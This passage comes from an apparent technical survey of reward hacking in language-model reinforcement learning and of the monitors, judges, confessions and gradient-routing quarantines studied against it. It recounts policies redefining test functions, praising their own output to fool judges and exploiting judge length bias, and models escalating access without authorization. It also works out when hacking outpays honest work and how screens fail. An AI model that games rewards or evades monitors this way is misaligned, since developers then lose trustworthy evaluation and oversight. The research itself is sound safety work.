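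Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 774 million parameters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). For summarization, they used up to 60,000 human judgments and 2 million training episodes. They retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far.

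Labelers preferred the resulting summaries on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71% for the posts) when comparing them with summaries from a run that collected the same number of labels, all at the start. These comparisons are noisy, since on the Reddit posts the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. On the simpler task of continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, collecting labels at the start worked as well as collecting them throughout training.

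Ziegler and colleagues also tried to make the reward model and the policy share one network, hoping that the policy's training would improve the reward model and keep it strong enough to resist exploitation. Several attempts failed, which they attribute to the imbalance in the data. Training used 2 million episodes and at most 60,000 labels, or at least 33 episodes per label. Keeping the network good at both tasks would take many passes over the labels, which leads to overfitting. A misbehavior detector built into the policy would have the same problem if people had to label its examples.

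Collecting fresh labels did not ensure that they were good, either. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to check that a summary is accurate. Labels had to arrive quickly to keep up with the policy, which made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time. They recommend working in batches instead, freezing the reward model while the policy trains, then collecting new labels without rushing, and repeating the cycle.

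Both groups collected labels faster at the start of a run than at the end. Under Ziegler and colleagues' schedule, three quarters of the labels planned for the run itself had arrived by the halfway point. Collecting most labels early suits a reward model that mostly needs to learn the task, but is less suitable for a misbehavior detector because a policy may discover a new hack late in training, when few labels are coming in.

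### A rule that keeps correcting the judge

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen judge with an updated one on math problems with known answers. Their judge is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

A simpler option would be a rule that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The rule is almost always right when it accepts a solution, but it often rejects correct solutions in an unusual format. On a benchmark of 1,098 solutions, half of them correct, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, giving a precision of 96% but a recall of only 63%. Hong and colleagues therefore let the reward model score the policy, and used the rule to keep the reward model accurate. Each training step has two stages.

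1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The training code picks one solution that the rule accepts, as a positive example. An assistant language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the rule checks that the new answer no longer matches. The reward model then trains on the pair.

The second stage uses the loss

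$$-\log \sigma\big(R(o_{\text{pos}}) - R(o_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's raw score and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the altered one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13.

The rule has high precision on the positive examples but is less reliable on the negative ones, because 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected on the benchmark were correct. The share of mislabeled negatives should be lower in training, since the assistant is told to introduce an error.

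The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, as percentages of problems solved. The first two benchmarks are the easiest, and the last two contain competition problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rule as reward | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.4 | 30.8 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP | 84.6 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 87.7 |
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 58.1 |
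| OlympiadBench | 20.2 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 23.2 |
| Math Odyssey | 39.3 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 44.2 |

With a frozen reward model, training made the policy much worse than it had been at the start. The five scores in the frozen column average about 29.2, though the paper prints 38.91. The collapse began around step 120, when accuracy on MATH500 dropped from about 58% while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. When the reward model kept learning, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A second model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern, as its MATH500 score fell from 29.6 to 20.7 with the frozen reward model and rose to 34.9 with the updated one.

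With the frozen reward model, the policy lost the largest share of its score on OlympiadBench (over 90%) and the smallest on SVAMP. This fits the earlier theory's prediction that hacking is most advantageous where honest work gets the least reward. The evidence is weak, though, because the scores come from test problems, not the problems on which the policy learned to hack.

### Reading the result of *Cooper*

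Every label in *Cooper* depends on the known answers and the rule, which the policy could not edit. The reward model never trained on its own score or on the policy's success. The result is therefore good evidence that outside labels can keep a judge useful while the policy trains against it, but it is not evidence about a gate that learns from the task reward.

Hong and colleagues found that the updated reward model's accuracy stayed near 89.7% during the run, varying by less than half a point. They measured this on the fixed benchmark, which contains other models' solutions, so the reward model could have kept its score while accepting a new kind of hack from the policy. The policy kept solving more problems, which is better evidence that the reward model remained reliable.

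It is also unclear why the updates worked, because the pairs leave out the most relevant examples. All the negatives are altered versions of correct solutions, so a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly never becomes a negative example. If the rule accepts none of the 16 solutions, the problem yields no pair. The updates therefore don't correct the reward model on problems the policy cannot solve, where the policy has the most to gain from hacking.

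Hong and colleagues think that the updates close each loophole as the policy finds it. The extra pairs may instead have made the reward model better in general, or its constant small changes may have kept any one exploit from working for long. A useful control would update the reward model with pairs from a policy that it does not score. If that also prevented the collapse, the benefit would not come from adapting to the policy.

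The rule also did almost as well when used directly as the reward. The updated reward model beat it by at most 1.4 points on any benchmark and did slightly worse on OlympiadBench. So a developer with labels this good on every problem has little need for a learned judge. A learned judge would matter more if the labels covered only some problems and it had to generalize to the rest, which *Cooper* did not test.

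### A new verifier in every round

*Cooper*'s reward model keeps its weights from one step to the next, along with any flaws it has learned. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by restarting training in each round. Its policy, the prover, solves grade-school math problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. A prompt assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, and the sneaky prover earns it for incorrect solutions that receive the same rating.

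At the start of each round, the verifier restarts from its initial weights and trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers. These solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then restarts from its own initial weights and trains against the new verifier, which is frozen. Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds, so the method is a thorough form of the replay that GAN researchers use to reduce forgetting.

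Kirchner and colleagues give a theoretical reason to train the verifier first. They want a helpful prover whose solutions are always correct and always accepted (completeness), and a verifier that rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same class (soundness). They proved that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as possible. The proof assumes that provers can represent any mapping from problems to solutions, and it does not guarantee that training finds the equilibrium.

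In the experiments, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to produce convincing wrong solutions. To check that this wasn't because it shared weights with the helpful prover, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. A verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks from round 2 on, throughout the attackers' 8,000 training steps. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks still worked until round 4.

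A verifier as large as the prover did worse and did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they cannot rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. A quarantine whose detector is a copy of the policy may have the same problem.

One variant resembles ordinary training of a policy against a detector. It has no roles, and the prover's only reward is the verifier's score. In each round, the prover trained until it solved fewer than 20% of its problems, because it had learned to raise its score without solving them. The researchers labeled solutions from throughout the decline and added them to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the decline generally took longer to begin. However, the new verifiers did not always resist the other two attacks better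 than earlier ones did, so the labels helped most against the kind of attack that had produced them.

In another variant, the reward put correctness ahead of persuasion, and the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to succeed. The researchers guess that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, which would let a verifier tell them apart without checking the math. A misbehavior detector could take the same shortcut if all the hacks in its data came from one stage of training and looked alike.

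The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check within 45 seconds, but the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

### An opponent that learns while the judge stays frozen

All the updated judges so far needed labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judges the policy's answers. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is weaker than the policy and stays frozen. A critic learns instead of the judge. It reads the policy's solution to a math problem and argues against it before the judge decides.

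The policy and the critic are the same network with different prompts. The judge votes eight times on each solution. The policy's reward is the fraction $r$ of votes it receives, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. The known answers are used only to measure the outcome, not for training.

To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts $a$ correct and $b$ incorrect solutions, and rejects $c$ correct and $d$ incorrect ones, it is

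$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a random one. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.63. If the policy then learns to get 68 of the correct solutions and 25 of the incorrect ones accepted, accuracy is still 73%, but the MCC falls to 0.25.

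Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was also slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues say their statistics overstate the certainty of this comparison by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer without known answers would not know when to stop training.

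In preliminary experiments, training with a frozen critic gave results that were the same as or worse than training without a critic. This supports training both sides of a contest together. When the researchers paired policies and critics from nearby points in training, they saw progress at first, then a plateau, with no clear cycling of the kind seen in GANs.

But the critic learned to win votes, which did not always require finding errors. In early runs without a length limit, it soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to a hacked judge by default, unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they also stop the critic from explaining subtle errors. When one prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training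 but rarely by the end, because conceding earned it less reward.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly according to the known answers. It learned to do so reasonably well, which shows that it could judge solutions. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict. A developer who wants a detector would do better with the classifier than with the debater, but using the classifier brings back the need for labels.

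Removing the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words weakened it and made hacking faster. With this weaker judge, adding a third turn in which the policy answers the critic raised the final accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic alone.

These runs also suggest that hacks can spread to new problems. When trained on only a fifth of the training problems, a policy that learned from known answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, while a policy that learned from the judge's votes showed a smaller gap in reward. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that a policy trained to game code tasks also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. It also reports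 that an auditor trained to detect exploits in one domain helped to suppress them in others. A detector may therefore not need examples of every hack, but a few hackable problems may be enough to teach the policy a general habit of hacking.

### Repairing a fixed judge by hand

Developers can also leave the judge frozen and change its input. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a language model that simulates the environments AI agents work in. For example, given a command, it predicts what the terminal would print. In reinforcement learning, a separate language model judges the prediction by comparing it with the real output and scoring it from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. The scores add up to a reward between 5 and 25.

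The policy learned to praise its own output in the predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. The Qwen Team responded with three changes.

- On some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25 points. The judge's score and the program's count at a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions now separate content with only one right value from content that can vary. The first kind has to match exactly, so praise inserted there earns nothing.
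- The training code extracts only the predicted output, so the judge never reads the policy's reasoning.

The team describes its solutions as effective, but the first change would probably not have been enough by itself. If the ratio applies to a single prediction, praise that raises the judge's score by 5 points adds 4.5 to the reward, while a failed check subtracts only 2.5. The exact matching removes the gain from praise. These solutions didn't require training the judge, but someone had to notice the praise first, and a hack that nobody notices would continue to be rewarded.

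### One network that acts and reports

The policy may be the best detector of its own cheating. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write a confession after each answer, saying where the answer fell short. The confession is rewarded for honesty, regardless of how well the answer did. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so one network is both actor and detector.

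*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes the result as a low rate of false negatives, meaning the model seldom failed to report misbehavior. A low overall rate does not establish that confessions stay accurate when the model has learned to give answers that exploit the main reward. If such answers made up one in twenty cases of misbehavior and the model denied every one, the overall rate would rise by only five percentage points.

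The separate reward is essential to the design. Suppose a cheating answer earns 1 point and an honest confession earns another $H$ points. A false denial also earns $H$, unless whoever scores the confession catches it, which happens with probability $p$. Admitting the cheating then earns $1+H$ points in total, while denying it earns $1+(1-p)H$ on average, so admitting it has the higher expected reward for any $p$ above zero.

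This changes if a quarantine acts on the confession. If admitting also removes the answer's 1 point, and a single total reward trains both the answer and the confession, then admitting earns $H$ and denying earns $1+(1-p)H$ on average. Honesty earns more only if $pH$ is greater than 1. If half of denials are caught ($p = 0.5$), $H$ must be more than twice what cheating earns. Confessions are therefore safer as a record for developers to read than as a trigger for the quarantine. Gradient routing would weaken the incentive to deny, because it lets a flagged answer keep its reward.

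*HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, tested what happens when self-reports do affect the reward. It compared a training penalty based on a self-report probe with one based on a detector trained on labeled behavior. Late in training, cheating was rare under both, at 0.8% and 1.0% respectively. The self-report probe's failure was false alarms on honest work rather than concealment. Its average score on honest programs that passed the tests reached 0.37, which lowered their reward by 0.75 points, while the other detector's average stayed at 0.01. The policy also solved fewer new problems honestly under the self-report penalty, 16.8% against 21.5%, although with seven pairs of runs this difference could be chance.

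Sharing weights could also make the model's answers worse, because training it to confess changes the weights that produce them. *Split Personality Training* tries to avoid this by putting the honest reporter into an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched on only for the report. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the model's ordinary behavior. This is almost the reverse of a quarantine, because the removable part holds the detector and any misbehavior stays in the main network.

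### Labels, weights and rewards compared

The cases differ in ways that matter for a quarantine: what trains the judge, whether it shares weights with the policy, and how its reward relates to the policy's.

| Component | What trains it | Shares weights with the policy? | Its objective and the policy's | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor, Christiano and colleagues | Preferences over recent clips | No | Separate | Better than early labels alone |
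| Reward model, Ziegler and colleagues | Human choices among recent texts | No; sharing failed | Separate | Better for summaries, no gain for style |
| Reward model, Hong and colleagues | A rule with known answers | No | Separate | Prevented the collapse |
| Verifier, Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers | No | Opposed to the sneaky role | Harder to fool, unless as large as the prover |
| Critic, Kenton and colleagues | A frozen judge's votes | Yes | Opposed | Judge reliable for longer, given word limits |
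| Judge, *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Nothing (frozen) | No | None | Exploited until the team changed the scoring |
| Confessions, OpenAI | A separate honesty reward | Yes | Separate | Few missed reports overall |

The source of a judge's labels explains the outcomes best. Every judge that stayed accurate by learning had labels that the policy could not rewrite. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that without such labels, in a system called URPO, purely self-generated reward signals often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. The debate critic is a partial exception, since it had no labels and still helped. But the judge it helped was frozen and already fairly good, and the critic's own statements became less honest during training.

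Sharing weights does not by itself stop a network from learning both roles. The failure that Ziegler and colleagues describe came from having too few labels for the size of the policy's training run. In the debate experiments, one network learned both roles, and each had plenty of data because the judge's votes supply a reward for every critique. Sharing still had side effects. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover get worse toward the end of each round, perhaps because the sneaky role was changing the same weights.

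No row in the table covers a judging component that is rewarded when the policy is, as a gate trained on the task reward would be. The closest case is the critic, whose reward also comes from the judge's votes but has the opposite sign to the policy's. Even so, the critic drifted from finding errors toward winning votes. A gate whose reward had the same sign as the policy's would, like the critic, be rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes, but it would not be rewarded for exposing the policy's mistakes.

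*Cooper*'s training loop would be convenient for testing such a gate. Researchers could replace a growing share of the rule's verdicts with those of the reward model, and measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest solutions instead of on a fixed benchmark. The toy model of two kinds of cheating predicts a threshold beyond which the policy and the judge stop correcting each other and start to agree.

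## Reinforcement learning experiments: fixed monitors that penalize or screen

When the monitor stays fixed during a run, only the policy adapts, so collusion and misrouting cannot happen. The failures that remain are a baseline for judging a quarantine that learns. The most direct measurements come from the coding environment where a program can redefine run_tests().

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B there for 200 steps, with 256 attempts per step and three random seeds per condition. They counted a program as a hack if it passed its own version of run_tests() but failed the real tests. The untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. When trained without a countermeasure, the model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked in about 79% of evaluations, even though the evaluations gave the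 test function other names. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

They compared five monitors:

- a perfect monitor that knows the true label of every attempt
- two degraded copies, which flip labels at random so that 90% or 70% of verdicts are right
- a linear probe, trained on examples of this loophole and two related ones
- a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5

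Each monitor served as a 3.0-point penalty in some runs and as a screen in others.

With the perfect monitor, hacking in the final evaluation was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Models trained either way solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. With the probe, no penalty run hacked, but one of three screening runs did. With the judge, two of three screening runs hacked, while the penalty still protected against hacking.

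Runs tended either to stay nearly free of hacking or to reach a hacking rate of 40% to 60%. Each method was tested in 15 runs, using five monitors and three seeds. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended with hacking rates above 20%. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time. At equal monitor accuracy, the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more coding problems than the penalized models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3.

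### How perfect screening can still teach hacking

A policy can still hack when a perfect screen removes every hack from the update. Wong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten seeds and 400 steps, and four of the ten runs hacked.

They trace this to the definition of a hack. A program that redefines `run_tests()` but also solves the problem is not a hack, so it stays in the update and earns the full reward. As an invented example of how strong the effect can be, suppose the policy truly solves a problem 20% of the time and makes 20 attempts, half of which redefine the tests.

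| Attempts | Truly solved | Hacks | Honest failures | Average reward after screening | Average reward with a 3.0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that redefine the tests | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 that do not | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Screening drops the eight hacks, so the only remaining programs that redefine the tests are the two that work. Redefinition then looks like a sure way to succeed, and the update makes it more common even though no hack contributed. The penalty instead lowers the hacks to 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, so redefinition has no advantage. A screen that flags any redefinition of the tests, whether or not the program works, would avoid the problem. Wong and colleagues come closer to this by pairing screening with a monitor sensitive enough to also catch most attempted hacks.

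A quarantine that discards flagged attempts has the same weakness. If it removes a suspicious technique only when the technique was needed to cheat, the technique succeeds in every remaining attempt that uses it.

### A penalty that leaves hacking profitable

The one penalty run that broke out in 2025 used the monitor with 90% accuracy. Around step 50, a few hacks slipped through and raised the average reward for hacking above the overall average. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of attempts, or 50 of the 256 in a batch. A caught hack earned 0.5 points and a missed one 3.5, so the average was

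$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest program that fails the tests earns 0.5, so hacking was the better choice whenever the policy could not solve the problem.

GRPO makes missed hacks affect the policy more than caught ones. Suppose 15 of a group's 16 attempts fail without hacking and the other is a hack. If the monitor catches the hack, all 16 attempts get a reward of 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the catch. If the monitor misses it, the hack gets an advantage of about +3.9.

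*Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4.0, which would lower the average hack to −0.10. The required size depends on the monitor's false alarms as well as its misses, because those reduce the reward for honest work. Let $c$ be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, $P$ the penalty, and $s$ the policy's chance of solving the problem. Assuming that an uncaught hack always passes the tests, a hack is worth $3.5 - cP$ on average and an honest attempt $0.5 + 3s - fP$. Hacking is worth more when

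$$s < 1 - \frac{P\,(c-f)}{3}$$

The monitor with 90% accuracy has $c=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. With a penalty of 3.0, hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems on average, so its solve rate on many of them was probably below 20%. A penalty above 3.75 would make hacking the worse choice even on problems that the policy never solves. The monitor with 70% accuracy would need a penalty above 7.5, and no penalty would be enough with a monitor that guesses at random.

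Large penalties can also discourage correct solutions. With a 7.5-point penalty, a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flags would receive −4.0. Wong and colleagues tested a penalty of up to 6.0 points that grew with the monitor's score, and in 40% of those runs the policy's success rate fell below half its starting level. The average penalty had become almost as large as the reward for correct code, which left little signal about correctness. Penalties that were too small or were applied too rarely did not stop hacking.

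The formula also predicts more hacking on harder problems, and the 2026 experiments found this. On the standard problem set, where the untrained model succeeded 20% of the time, all the unmonitored runs hacked. On an easier set with a starting rate of 49%, only 60% of them did, and those that hacked began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so easier problems seem to prevent some hacking rather than just delay it. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs with a monitor.

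### A screen that removes too much

Screening cannot make hacking a losing strategy the way a penalty can, because it still reinforces every hack that the monitor misses. False alarms make this worse, since each one removes an honest attempt that would have competed with the missed hacks.

For example, a group of 16 attempts might contain three honest solutions, one hack that the monitor misses and 12 failures. The four programs that pass each get an advantage of about +1.73, so three quarters of the upward push goes to honest work. If the monitor wrongly flags and removes the three solutions and nine of the failures, only the hack and three failures remain. The hack's advantage is still about +1.73, but it now receives all of the upward push.

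Wong, Engels and Nanda call this over-screening. In one run with the probe, the screen eventually removed more than half of all attempts, and hacks came to make up the vast majority of the rest. In a run with the judge, the screen removed nearly everything, and hacks reached about 100% of the remainder. Once this happens, hacking can increase sharply within a few steps, even while the monitor's accuracy remains high.

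This helps explain why the judge did so much better as a penalty than as a screen. During training it was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so most of its errors must have been false alarms. The penalty lowered the reward for honest work that the judge wrongly flagged, and the models learned less coding, whereas screening discarded that work and emptied the batch.

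A gate that learns to quarantine flagged attempts by discarding them could drift into the same state. To catch this, developers could track the share of attempts that pass the screen and stop the update when too few remain.

### Why accuracy predicts poorly

In the 2025 experiments, a penalty from the probe, which was 80% accurate during training, resulted in 0% hacking. Hacking averaged 15% with the monitor that had 90% accuracy and random errors, so the less accurate probe seems to have given better protection.

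The probe's 80% accuracy barely measures how well it caught hacks. A run contains 51,200 attempts, and none of the probe's penalty runs had more than three hacks, so nearly all of its roughly 10,000 errors per run were false alarms. If the probe caught every hack and flagged 20% of honest attempts, then $c-f$ was $1.0-0.2=0.8$. For the monitor with random errors, it was $0.9-0.1$, also 0.8. By the formula above, the two monitors would then discourage hacking equally well.

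The remaining difference comes from a single run, since the policy hacked in only one of the three runs with the random-error monitor. If the chance of hacking were one in three in every run, whichever monitor was used, all three probe runs would still be free of hacking about 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that the probe may also have reacted to precursors of hacking, which would make its false alarms more useful than random ones, but they did not test this.

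The 2026 paper gives more evidence that accuracy is the wrong measure. It lists how probes performed on held-out examples at different alarm thresholds. The last column gives $c-f$ in percentage points.

| Probe and threshold | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, high | 67% | 13% | 1% | 12 |
| Coding, standard | 76% | 51% | 10% | 41 |
| Coding, low | 70% | 88% | 40% | 48 |
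| Medical chat, standard | 62% | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Medical chat, lowered | 61% | 75% | 48% | 27 |

Among the coding probes, the standard threshold is the most accurate, but the low one separates hacks from honest work better. In medical chat, the two thresholds are almost equally accurate, but one catches four times as many hacks. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more hacks.

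Measuring $c-f$ before training is not enough if it changes during the run. Two of their judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of hacks before training and flagged about 4% of honest attempts. But models trained under the GLM penalty hacked less and solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained under the Qwen penalty. Penalties from monitors that made random errors, with 70% and 90% accuracy, stopped hacking at least as well as penalties from probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that policies can learn to escape real monitors, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

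The 2025 probe's success does not extend to all probes. That probe was trained on examples of the same hack it was meant to prevent. In 2026, Wong and colleagues trained their standard coding probe on examples of deception in unrelated tasks, and the policy hacked in most of the runs where the probe was used as a penalty. When they again trained a probe on examples of the hack itself, it suppressed hacking, though on a somewhat easier set of problems. Such examples exist only after someone has noticed the hack, which limits what a frozen detector can do about new hacks.

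### A 16-point fall in accuracy

In the 2025 runs where the policy hacked despite a probe or judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In runs where the policy did not hack, accuracy fell slightly or rose modestly. Wong, Engels and Nanda caution that there were too few runs to calculate standard errors, or to conclude that the fall was related to hacking or came from evasion.

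A fall of that size can also occur without any change in the monitor's error rates. Suppose a monitor always clears 95% of honest attempts and always catches 75% of hacks. At the start of training there are almost no hacks, so its accuracy is about 95%. If 80% of attempts are hacks at the end, its accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.79$$

The larger share of hacks causes this entire 16-point fall. A test of a jointly trained detector should therefore report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately at each stage. Combined accuracy could make a stable detector appear to decay, and could hide real decay in a run with few hacks.

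### Medical advice and biographies

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses a second environment in which the policy answers patients' questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis. In the version that Wong and colleagues describe in full, an answer that agrees with a reference physician earns a reward of 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis never earns the full reward, but it is easier than making the right diagnosis.

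A standard probe penalty did not reduce this behavior. Wong and colleagues then lowered the alarm threshold, replaced hard questions with easier ones, and switched from a penalty to screening. Together, these changes cut the behavior by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Correct answers fell by 1.2 points. A judge-based penalty with a lower threshold, easier questions and a stronger judge cut the behavior by 23.2 points without reducing correct answers. Removing the changes one at a time showed that each had helped.

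In a third environment, the policy writes short biographies and is rewarded too heavily for the number of facts, which encourages it to invent them. The improved judge reduced this behavior by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only about 9. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The easier questions and the switch to screening slightly hurt the probe's results here, so a recipe that works in one environment may not work in another.

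All three environments have a known loophole and clear labels, and every run used the same small model. Real training mixes many tasks and includes hacks that nobody has defined in advance.

### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its large models, says the company uses monitors to look for reward hacking during reinforcement learning but does not train directly against their verdicts. When a monitor finds a problem, staff look for the cause and fix the task or its reward. In a test on realistic hacks, a key part of the monitoring system flagged about 90% of them often enough for each to count as a severe issue. One hack it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

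The monitors' verdicts can still affect training through those repairs. Anthropic therefore develops fixes on separate data and keeps its outer layer of monitors out of that process. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this kind of feedback is still dangerous, because using monitoring results for anything except a last-resort alarm will push models toward obfuscation.

After early internal use revealed misbehavior such as models escalating their access without authorization, Anthropic also added tasks that penalize it. These tasks give no reward for completing the work, so a model gains nothing by misbehaving covertly. In the coding environment, however, a hack that goes undetected earns 3.5 points.

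A technical error let reward code read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, covering computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research lists a separate, smaller exposure near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and another involving Opus 4.

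Anthropic is uncertain how much the exposure changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model solved math problems just as well after its written reasoning was replaced with a paraphrase, which is evidence against a hidden code in its math reasoning. The test does not measure the effect of the error, which would require a comparison with a model trained without it.

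A later Anthropic disclosure, reported on the trading platform Webull, put the leakage at 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that leakage has declined since Mythos Preview. New controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. The same report describes a data error that trained Mythos 5 to perform some undesirable behaviors it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught and fixed the error during training. If a quarantine's detector shares weights with the policy, examples of misbehavior meant for the detector could likewise train the policy to misbehave.

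## Reinforcement learning experiments: quarantine by gradient routing

Unlike a penalty or a screen, gradient routing creates no incentive for a policy to favor hacks that the monitor misses. But a missed hack still updates the neurons that the developers will keep, so the method works only if those neurons learn little from it.

### A gridworld with few labels

Cloud and colleagues ran the first reinforcement learning test, using a small grid. A marker on a goal square means that the training code can identify that square, and the oversight level is the average share of goal squares with markers. The policy also sees the markers, so it can behave differently when nobody will check.

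One comparison policy got a reward of −1 for reaching a marked ghost and +1 for reaching any other goal. It learned to avoid marked ghosts but walk to unmarked ones when they were closer than the diamond. Another comparison policy trained only on episodes with a known outcome. Below 40% oversight, it never learned the best route, however long it trained. The routed policy, with its gate set to the diamond expert, did about as well at 5% oversight as these two did at 30%, and it was still somewhat useful at 1%.

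At 1% oversight, the task reward trains the gate in about 99% of the episodes that end at a goal, yet this did not ruin the separation here. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a gate gains little from misrouting if the quarantined module keeps earning reward. The setup was also forgiving, because the task treated diamonds and ghosts symmetrically and the designers set the gate by hand after training, so the gate's own mistakes could not carry over into the final policy. The learned gate still contributed something, since when Cloud and colleagues fixed it at an equal blend, routing produced some specialization early on, which then faded.

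The final policy's one flaw was that it would walk onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, though it almost never headed for one. The reward had never penalized walking onto ghosts, and deleting the ghost expert removed the policy's attraction to them without making it avoid them.

### How GRAFT balances its two adapters

Ward and colleagues adapted the method to pretrained language models and named it GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). They freeze the original model and add two equally large sets of neurons to every layer. One set forms the retain adapter, which is kept, and the other forms the forget adapter, which is later ablated. Together, the adapters add about 0.7% to the 8 billion parameters of Qwen3-8B. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and anchor updates train only the retain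 adapter.

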